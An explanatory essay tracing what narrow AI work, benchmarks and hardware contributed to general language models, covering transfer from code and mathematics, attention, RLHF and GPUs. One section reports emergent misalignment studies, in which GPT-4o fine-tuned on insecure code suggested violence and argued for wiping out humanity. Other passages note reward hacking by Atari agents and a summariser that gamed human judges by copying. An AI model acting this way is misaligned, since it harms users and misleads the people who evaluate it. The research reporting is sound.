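Developers put a lot of computer code into the training data of language models, even those not meant for programming, because many believe it improves reasoning in general. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su et al., 2025) tested this by training 64 small models from scratch. In one experiment, six models each trained on the same amount of data, with between 0% and 100% code. Compared with the model trained on no code, the one with 25% code scored 3.4% higher at reasoning in ordinary language, the best result of the six, and the one trained only on code scored 18.3% lower.

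Knowledge of the world, measured by tasks such as trivia questions, declined as the share of code in the training data grew. It was 3.4% lower with 25% code and 31% lower with 75%. The total amount of data was fixed, so code replaced prose that might have contained relevant facts. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that code interferes with learning facts.

The order of training mattered too. A model trained first on code and then mostly on prose reasoned 8.8% better than one trained only on prose, despite seeing less than half as much prose. But its world knowledge was about 14% worse, judging from how the two models compared with a third. Training first on a mixture of code and prose, then mostly on prose, improved both reasoning and world knowledge.

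These results are for models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It isn't clear what the models learned from code. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) suggests that small models learn to follow constraints from code, since brackets in code almost always balance and quotation marks come in pairs. This hypothesis concerns why such models get better at writing commands for software tools, and it may not explain better reasoning.

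### Rewards that a computer can check

Developers now also give pretrained models extra training on mathematics and programming problems, using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, describe a typical version:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer can be checked automatically.
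2. Have it write 16 separate solutions.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, the solution must pass every test. For science questions with open-ended answers, a small language model does the checking.
4. Compare each reward with the average for that problem.
5. Adjust the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the others less likely, then repeat with new problems.

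In the usual algorithm, called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. Cheng and colleagues therefore removed problems that a weak model solved at least 15 times out of 16.

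In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, whereas in *supervised fine-tuning* it learns to imitate, word by word, solutions written by others. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model already finds occasionally, although it can build on these over many rounds.

### Do gains in mathematics carry over?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models already tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects, but gains carried over better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained by imitation.

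These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately with each method on the same mathematics problems. For the imitation version, they used only the correct solutions from a larger model. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
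| GPQA (advanced science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Imitation improved science and planning but did a lot of damage elsewhere. With reinforcement learning, no score in the table fell and several rose.

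Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement version, this ratio was about 80% on other reasoning tasks and 29% on tasks that need little reasoning. But a relative gain can be very large when the starting score is low. Planning accounts for more than four-fifths of the first figure, and CoQA for more than four-fifths of the second. The original model scored about 10% on both, and may have done so only because it was bad at giving answers in the expected form. The evidence that imitation harmed the model is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement broadly improved it, since imitation lowered all four scores on tasks that need little reasoning.

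The researchers think that imitation disturbs a network's internal representations more than reinforcement does. On mathematics problems, the representations moved more than twice as far under imitation as under reinforcement. But on tasks that need little reasoning, they moved almost equally far (38.2 against 36.9), even though imitation sharply lowered scores and reinforcement raised them, so distance alone can't explain the difference in scores.

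Other studies disagree about whether training on mathematics helps with programming. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which training only on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but worsened programming by 3.23%. The difficulty of the problems is one possible reason. Cheng and colleagues compared training on harder mathematics problems with training on a full range of difficulty. The harder set produced better mathematics scores but lowered the score on an easy programming benchmark from 82.3% to 73.1%. It made little difference to scores on a harder programming benchmark.

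### Mathematics benefits from almost anything

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four areas at a time. The logic problems were about islands where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to the model's score on each test.

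| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on problems about liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics barely helped with puzzles and did little for logic. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern across six areas in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other areas, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic, reading tables and predicting what a program will do.

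The gains in the science column may have little to do with science. The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the model started at about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. It scored 19.6% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, which is still worse than guessing.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found a clearer case of the same problem. A model that practised finding counterexamples to mathematical statements went from 13% to 65% on a general mathematics test. Its original score was so low largely because it didn't put its answers where the scoring program looked for them. A first stage of imitation raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning added the other ten points, which are more likely to reflect better mathematics.

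Training on a second area can also undo earlier progress. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% in science. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%, but a model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. Mixing the areas worked better in some cases, including logic and science. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a simple mixture of all six areas worked about as well for each area as training on that area alone, and sometimes better.

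Mathematics isn't always the easiest subject to improve by training on other subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies for models trained on one of four areas and tested on another. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the original model, but mathematics was the hardest area to improve and the most useful to train on. These guaranteed minimums aren't directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' measured scores, but they are a reason not to treat the pattern in the table as a general law.

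### When narrow training changes behaviour everywhere

Narrow training can have broad harmful effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. Other researchers have produced this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in many models, using wrong medical advice, rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and sometimes data in which each example looked innocent.

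Domingues and colleagues count only changes in behaviour that aren't due to lost ability, because a damaged model may also give bad answers. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers. Those models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers in the training data must have caused the change, rather than fine-tuning itself.

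The effect seems to depend partly on components that a network uses for many purposes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined the *attention heads*, the parts that carry information from one word to another, in separately fine-tuned models. Some of the same heads were involved in the misalignment of several models. Restoring the original output of five heads in each model reduced the misalignment more than doing the same for comparable heads chosen at random.

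What a model learned before fine-tuning matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model could already play, while others point to the intentions that the data imply or to the training process itself. On any of these accounts, GPT-4o could already write about violence, and training on insecure code changed when it did so. The result shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that it can teach a broad skill.

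### Creating skill or drawing it out

The gains in mathematics could have a similar explanation. Practice on logic problems might create a general ability to reason, which helps with mathematics. Or the model might already have learned the mathematics from its broad pretraining, and any practice at working through problems carefully might make it use what it knows. If the second explanation is right, narrow training is a much less important source of general ability, because the breadth comes from the pretraining.

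One way to tell them apart is to use training that couldn't teach mathematics. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which a model's mathematics improved a lot after training on a single example, or after random or deliberately wrong rewards. These methods worked well on Qwen models but much less well on other families, which suggests that Qwen already had the skill. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that practice on ordinary chat requests, with responses scored by a model trained to rate them, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as practice on mathematics with checked answers.

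Another test, *pass@k*, measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 64 attempts, the original model has a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only the one that training made more reliable.

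Yue and colleagues had reported results of this kind and concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't add fundamentally new reasoning abilities. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in competition mathematics for their smaller model, whose advantage over the original disappeared at 64 attempts, but their larger model stayed ahead throughout. On a logic puzzle that is probably rare in pretraining data, both sizes solved problems that the original models didn't solve even with many attempts. That result looks more like a new skill, though the number of solved problems also depends on how much randomness the researchers allow in the answers.

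However, both models had been trained on that kind of puzzle. Reinforcement learning seems most likely to have created skills in the areas that improved least from training on anything else. The gains that spread widely were mostly in mathematics, programming and science, which were probably common in the models' pretraining data. Cheng's and Yang's teams attribute the difference to pretraining, but neither controlled what was in that data. To test this explanation, someone would have to pretrain two similar models, one without any mathematics, and then give both the same training in logic.

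Experiments that start with an untrained network avoid this problem, because there is no earlier skill to draw out. The network trained on Amazon reviews must have learned about sentiment from predicting them, and this knowledge carried over to film reviews. The model that Aryabumi and colleagues trained on code before prose is the best evidence here that fairly narrow data can improve reasoning more broadly. But a fifth of its code data was markup, such as web pages and formatted documents, which contains a lot of ordinary writing, so the training was broader than it sounds.

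## What did narrow tasks and their benchmarks contribute?

Researchers can reuse a method developed for one task on another, even though a model trained on the first task may fail to transfer what it learned. Much of the design of today's chatbots came from such reuse. Their basic network was made for translating sentences, a technique that makes very deep networks trainable came from classifying photographs, and part of their training goes back to work on simulated robots and Atari games.

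### From translation to the transformer

In 2014, a typical neural translation system used an encoder to compress an English sentence into a list of numbers and a decoder to write the French sentence from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, so translations got much worse as sentences got longer.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers, h_j, for each English word j. Before the decoder writes French word i, a small network scores how relevant each English word is, and the scores become weights α_ij that add up to 1. The decoder then uses the weighted sum

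c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

This is called *attention*. When translating "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne", the system correctly matched the first French word, "zone", with the last English word, "Area". It learned to assign the weights from pairs of sentences as it learned to translate, without labels showing which words correspond.

The researchers trained the old and new designs on the same data and tested them on 3,003 other sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100 and depends on how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. Attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75, and to 28.45 with longer training. Moses, a conventional system with many separately tuned parts, scored higher, at 33.30, partly because the networks' vocabularies were limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences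 with only words from those vocabularies, the longer-trained network scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63.

Other researchers soon dealt with rare words by splitting them into common fragments, a method called byte-pair encoding. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) improved attention itself, and one version added 2.8 points to an English–German system's score.

These systems still used recurrent networks, which handle words one after another and therefore can't process a whole sentence in parallel. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and relied on attention alone. In their design, the transformer, each word has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into tables Q, K and V, they give

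Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much of every other word's value it receives.

The transformer scored 28.4 on the English–German test, two points above the previous best, with less than a third of the computation. Vaswani and colleagues tried it on one other task, working out the grammatical structure of sentences. With hardly any tuning, it scored 91.3, against 91.7 for the best system trained on the same 40,000 sentences. The two results hinted at generality, though only within language.

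Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described OpenAI's GPT-2 as a transformer that processes text as byte-pair fragments. Both its network design and its method of splitting text came from work on translation. The mixture-of-experts layer, which many large models now use, was also part of one of the systems the transformer outscored on the translation test.

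### From photographs to deep networks

In the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. They had about 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The table combines figures from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) with later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%.

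| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Features designed by people | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable weights that learned what to look for directly from the pictures. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest and finished about ten points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014, nearly every entry used deep learning.

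Language models inherited *dropout* from AlexNet, though not its convolutional design. Krizhevsky and colleagues used this then-new method, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to stop AlexNet from memorising its training pictures. Dropout later added 1.4 BLEU points to the English–German translation system in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. When Vaswani and colleagues removed dropout from a transformer, the model's BLEU score fell by 1.2 points.

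The 2015 winner solved a stranger problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18, even on the pictures it had trained on. In principle it should have done at least as well, since the extra layers could simply pass on what they received. Training somehow failed to find that solution. The researchers therefore added each block's input x to its output:

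y = F(x) + x

Now a block only has to learn F(x) = 0 to pass on its input unchanged. With one guess per image, this change cut the 34-layer network's error from 28.54% to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error hardly changed. It also made 152-layer networks practical. Kaiming He and colleagues expected these *residual connections* to help outside vision too, and two years later Vaswani and colleagues put one around every attention step in the transformer.

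### From simulated robots to chatbots

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but it is very hard to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg. People can usually tell which of two attempts is better, though. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. One network learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

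e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If R₁ is one point higher, for example, the chance is about 73%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. The agent then practised with the predicted rewards while people kept comparing new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added examples of people playing to the human preferences that agents learned from. Without using the games' own scores, their agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and beat people in two. They also found cases of *reward hacking*, where an agent earns predicted reward without doing what people want.

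Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to language, with pieces of text from GPT-2 instead of video clips. To keep the text readable, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the predicted reward, π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and the original model assign to the text, and β sets the size of the penalty. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

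Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a similar method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict the rankings.
3. The model practises on more requests, with the second network's predictions as its reward.

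People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. Later in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. Researchers first tested PPO, the algorithm used in the third step of InstructGPT's training, on simulated robots and Atari games.

This line of work added less breadth than the other two. GPT-3 had already learned about many subjects from text, and the new training mostly made it use that knowledge in the way people asked.

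### Taking the Go out of AlphaGo

The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began in March 2016, Brundage warned in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* against reading too much into the program's success. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games, part of it used features people had designed for Go, and its developers knew the game well. Brundage thought the field had mostly shown "general approaches for building narrow systems". He would be more impressed if self-play alone were enough, or if the same kind of network worked in other games.

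DeepMind went on to do both, removing more built-in knowledge each time.

| System | Learns from human games | Features designed for Go | Needs the rules to plan ahead | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | yes | yes | yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | no | no | yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | no | no | yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | no | no | no | the same three and 57 Atari games |

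AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and, after three days of self-play, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. MuZero learned to predict those consequences of its moves that matter for planning, such as who is likely to win, and matched AlphaZero at the board games. The general versions were therefore at least as strong as the specialised one.

Each game needed its own trained network, so Brundage's description still applies. But the method has also been used outside games. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor used it to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, the problem AlphaEvolve later worked on. Language models that train on problems with checkable answers also learn from their own attempts.

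### Projects that left little behind

In the 1970s and 1980s, developers of *expert systems* interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into if–then rules. MYCIN, from Stanford University, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. XCON used thousands to work out which parts belonged in a customer's computer order, and saved its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, a lot of money. The rules written for one of these tasks were no help with the other.

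MYCIN's developers tried to make it more general by removing its medical knowledge and offering the remaining program, EMYCIN, for use in other fields. It worked, but people had to write new rules for each field. When DeepMind took the Go knowledge out of AlphaGo, the program could learn it again from practice, and could learn chess too. Deep Blue was more like MYCIN, because without its chess knowledge and special chips, little would have remained except a search method that programmers had known for decades.

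IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a less clear case. It combined over a hundred techniques for finding and judging possible answers, and it learned from old quiz questions how much weight to give each technique. IBM then tried to make it a medical adviser, but one cancer centre in Texas gave up on its version after spending about $62 million. A quiz question has one short answer that is probably written down somewhere, but the best treatment for a particular patient often isn't. Today's language models answer both kinds of question without using Watson's design.

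Something similar happened to the Moses translation system, which was ahead in 2014 but contributed no parts to the transformer. The translated texts and scoring method from that period remained useful, and Bahdanau and colleagues even used Moses's script for splitting text into words.

The methods that survived contain very little that is specific to the tasks they came from. Attention was developed for machine translation and residual connections for image recognition, but neither depends on anything particular to language or images. That may be why they were easy to reuse. But this pattern comes from a few famous cases whose outcomes are already known, so it would need testing on less famous ones.

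### What can such a history prove?

Anyone who traces the parts of a modern chatbot back to their origins will find only the narrow projects that succeeded. Suppose researchers published 100,000 papers on narrow tasks and 20 of them supplied all the parts of a general system. Every part would have come from narrow work, even though 99.98% of the papers supplied nothing.

In a 2013 exchange about whether AI research was getting anywhere, Yudkowsky agreed that the typical machine learning paper was not progress towards general AI, but thought it was enough if a tiny fraction were. Jonah asked him to name some. The AlexNet paper would have been a good answer, but attention didn't appear until 2014 and residual connections until 2015. Important papers are also difficult to recognise early. In 2016, Brundage thought it was too soon to tell whether AlphaGo's main ideas would matter outside Go.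 Yudkowsky's remark is therefore compatible with the history, but it doesn't help much in deciding which narrow work to fund.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without these projects. Kaiming He and colleagues mention that at about the same time another group developed *highway networks*, which also let information skip layers. Ziegler and colleagues describe another team using human ratings to train a summariser. Convolutional networks were already translating without recurrence before the transformer, and they scored only two or three BLEU points lower. If any one of these papers hadn't appeared, a similar method would probably have arrived within a few years.

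That makes particular papers less important, but not necessarily the narrow tasks. The inventors of highway networks also tested them on images. To show that the tasks were unnecessary, we would need cases where people found the same methods without them. Predicting the next word might have been enough to lead people to attention, since a word can depend on another many sentences earlier. But next-word prediction was itself a fairly narrow task at the time, with its own benchmarks.

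The strongest argument that general AI inherited something from narrow AI is that some narrow tasks raised problems that general systems also face. Machine translation researchers needed a way to connect words that are far apart, and image researchers needed a way to train deep networks. Anyone building a large language model would have met both problems. A narrow task can therefore help when it forces researchers to solve a problem that many other tasks share, and when it is small enough for them to notice the solution. By contrast, the main problem in building an expert system was getting knowledge out of specialists, and every new field needed new specialists.

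### Shared data, a hidden test and one score

Narrow tasks also gave the field a way to settle arguments. The linguist Mark Liberman traces this method to the 1960s, when critics persuaded American funders that research on translation and speech recognition was producing claims nobody could check. When the defence research agency DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, it made all its teams use the same data and the same measure of success. *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), by the statistician David Donoho, calls this the common task framework. Competitors work on the same task with the same training data, and a referee scores their entries on data they haven't seen. Donoho credits the framework with much of machine learning's success.

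ImageNet worked this way. Russakovsky and colleagues published the training and test photographs but withheld the correct labels for the test. Teams uploaded their answers to a server, which scored them. This helps explain why AlexNet changed so many minds, since sceptics could hardly attribute its results to easier pictures or more lenient scoring.

A shared test can also show where an improvement comes from. In another part of the challenge, programs had to find every object in a picture. One team's 2013 program scored 22.6%. After the organisers provided more training pictures, the same program scored 26.3%, a gain of 3.7 points from the extra data. The team's improved program scored 32.0% with the same pictures, so the better method added another 5.7 points.

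As in automated searches for algorithms, people who keep the program with the best test score may be keeping one that was just lucky. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, and chance affects each one's score independently. If each program has an 80% chance of solving each problem on a 500-problem test, the luckiest would score about 86%. On ImageNet's 100,000 test pictures, with a true error rate of 5%, the luckiest would beat its true accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Real programs tend to fail on the same problems, so luck should raise the top score by less than these figures.

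In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested how much this kind of over-fitting had raised ImageNet scores. They collected new test pictures by closely following the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but programs that had done better on the old pictures nearly always did better on the new ones. The drop seems to have come mostly from the new pictures being slightly harder. In his recent book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt therefore trusts a benchmark's ranking of models more than the scores themselves.

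### SWE-bench Verified

For a while, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of how well language models write software. It consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a solution. Automatic tests then check whether the solution works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by paying software developers to remove unclear or unfair problems from the original SWE-bench.

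In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark describe OpenAI's audit. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected some correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions.

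That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer would score at most 83.6% if the tests rejected all of their solutions to those problems. The real limit is less exact, because a correct solution can pass a faulty test if it happens to match what the test's writer had in mind.

A model can also match it by having seen the answer. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This *contamination* is very hard to avoid when the problems and their solutions are on public websites. It also makes faulty tests worse, because a model that remembers the solution can pass tests that wrongly reject one worked out independently. At high scores, a further gain may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark flawed.

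Some earlier results are still useful. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, scores rose from 20% to 50% between agents that used the same language model. Contamination can't easily explain that rise, because both agents could draw on whatever the model had memorized. Comparing two different models that score within a few points of each other is much riskier.

Human preferences can be an unreliable target too. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise articles using 60,000 human comparisons, and it learned to copy whole sentences. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some judges checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences, a quick method that rewards copying.

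### Can a narrow benchmark measure generality?

A high score on one narrow test doesn't show that a system is general. In 2015, ResNet made fewer errors on ImageNet than a trained person, but it could only sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Two years later, the winning error rate had fallen so low that the organisers retired the contest.

Models trained on many narrow tasks can still do poorly on the requests people actually make. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large collections of standard language tasks and tested the resulting models, along with InstructGPT, on requests from OpenAI's customers. They compared each model's answers with those of a version of GPT-3 that had only learned to imitate people's answers. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons, while the models trained on the standard tasks won 27% and 30%. Nearly half of the customers' requests were for a piece of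 writing, and only 3.5% were for sorting something into categories. Benchmarks include many tasks with one right answer because these are easy to score, whether or not people need them.

InstructGPT even did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including French–English translation, until the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training back in. Someone who looked only at those tests might have thought InstructGPT was the worse model.

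Narrow benchmarks are better at measuring how general a *method* is than how general a single trained model is, because researchers can apply the same method to a second task and see if it still works. Testing the transformer on grammar was an early check of this kind, and applying MuZero to Atari games as well as board games was a stronger one. Testing a model's generality requires unfamiliar tasks, such as the puzzles in Chollet's ARC benchmark, and even these may become familiar once developers train for them.

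Researchers could use ImageNet to compare learning methods because every team had the same training pictures, and the organisers separately listed teams that used outside data. Companies that build language models each choose their own training data and usually keep it secret. When one model beats another on a benchmark, its developers may have found a better learning algorithm, or they may just have collected more text that resembles the test.

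## What did hardware and software built for other purposes contribute?

Part of what general AI is built on came from work that had nothing to do with AI. Attention and residual connections came from research on narrow tasks, but the chips that made large networks practical were developed for video games. The mathematical method behind today's training software is also older than its use in AI.

### Why a games chip suits a neural network

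A computer game stores each object as a mesh of triangles. To turn an object by 90 degrees, the computer multiplies the coordinates of every corner by the same small table of numbers. In two dimensions, a corner at (2, 1) moves to

(0 × 2 − 1 × 1, 1 × 2 + 0 × 1) = (−1, 2)

A layer of a neural network does the same kind of sum. If two of its units have the weights (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the inputs are 2 and 1, the units also compute −1 and 2. Both jobs involve a huge number of these sums, and most of the sums within one layer or one picture can be done at the same time.

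A graphics chip, or GPU, devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic than an ordinary processor, or CPU, which uses many of them to store recent data and work out which instruction comes next. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a games card with 240 simple cores to measure how much this helps in training deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled data. Published networks of this kind had only a few million weights at the time, partly because training took so long.

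The GPU was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU running well-optimised code. A network with 45 million weights could learn from a million examples in 29 minutes instead of more than a day. The speedup was largest for big networks, because their large matrices kept all the GPU's cores busy. A network made up of many small matrices ran only about ten times faster.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on a graphics card took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic. The rest was spent copying numbers between the computer's main memory and the card. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent over the examples in large batches.

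They wrote their program with CUDA, which Nvidia had released in 2007 so that people could use its graphics chips (GPUs) for other kinds of calculation. A few researchers had already run neural networks on GPUs, but they had to express the calculations as operations on images. With CUDA, a programmer divides a job into many small threads and groups them into blocks, and the threads in a block share a small, very fast memory.

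In 2012, AlexNet trained on two consumer graphics cards, with half of the network on each. In the same year, Google used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) described a system that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs, so research on large networks no longer required a company's data centre.

### Google's chips for its own products

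By the mid-2010s, Google was using neural networks in products such as search and translation, and every user request meant running a trained network again. To handle these requests, Google built the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, which Norman Jouppi and colleagues at the company described in 2017. The first TPU consisted largely of circuits for multiplying matrices, and it ran several of Google's narrow models, including AlphaGo.

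The first TPU could run networks but not train them, because it did its main arithmetic with small whole numbers. These are precise enough for a finished network but too coarse for the tiny adjustments made in training. The second version, from 2017, used a number format that could represent those adjustments. Google later trained its Gemini models on TPUs and used AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve to help design newer TPUs.

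TPUs are now a large business. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Google's TPU is a clearer example than the GPU of narrow AI contributing to general AI. Gamers would have bought graphics chips even if nobody had trained a neural network, whereas Google built the first TPU because it already had useful narrow models. The chip didn't depend on anything specific to search or translation, so Google could also use the next versions for general models.

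### Differentiation without the algebra

Fast arithmetic doesn't help researchers much if they have to spend weeks writing the program. To train a network, they need its gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Finding the gradient by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take 60 million runs for a single training step of AlexNet, one for each weight.

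*Automatic differentiation* gets all these numbers from one run forwards and one backwards. Suppose a network has one weight w, multiplies it by an input x to get a prediction y, and then squares the difference between y and the correct answer t:

1. y = w × x
2. L = (y − t)²

If w = 2, x = 3 and t = 5, the prediction is 6 and the error L is 1. The program then works backwards. For step 2, the error changes 2(y − t) = 2 times as fast as y. For step 1, y changes x = 3 times as fast as w. Multiplying these rates gives

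dL/dw = 2 × 3 = 6

So raising w slightly increases the error, and training should lower w. If w falls to 1.94, the prediction becomes 5.82 and the error drops to about 0.67. A real network has millions of weights and many more steps, but each step is simple enough that the formula for its rate of change is built into the software. The backward run takes only a few times as much computation as the forward one, however many weights there are.

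The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published this backward method in 1970 to study how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Neural network researchers arrived at the same idea, which they call backpropagation, but for a long time they usually worked out the formulas for each new network by hand and then coded them. A mistake in the algebra could make a good idea look bad, because the network would simply learn poorly.

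Theano, from the University of Montreal, removed most of this work around 2010. A researcher described the forward calculation, and Theano derived the gradient and produced code for a GPU. Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, did the same across many machines. At first, both required the researcher to describe the whole calculation before running any of it, which made errors hard to trace. PyTorch, which Facebook released in early 2017, runs each line as an ordinary Python program would and records the steps. A network can therefore take different steps for different inputs, and an error usually appears at the line that caused it.

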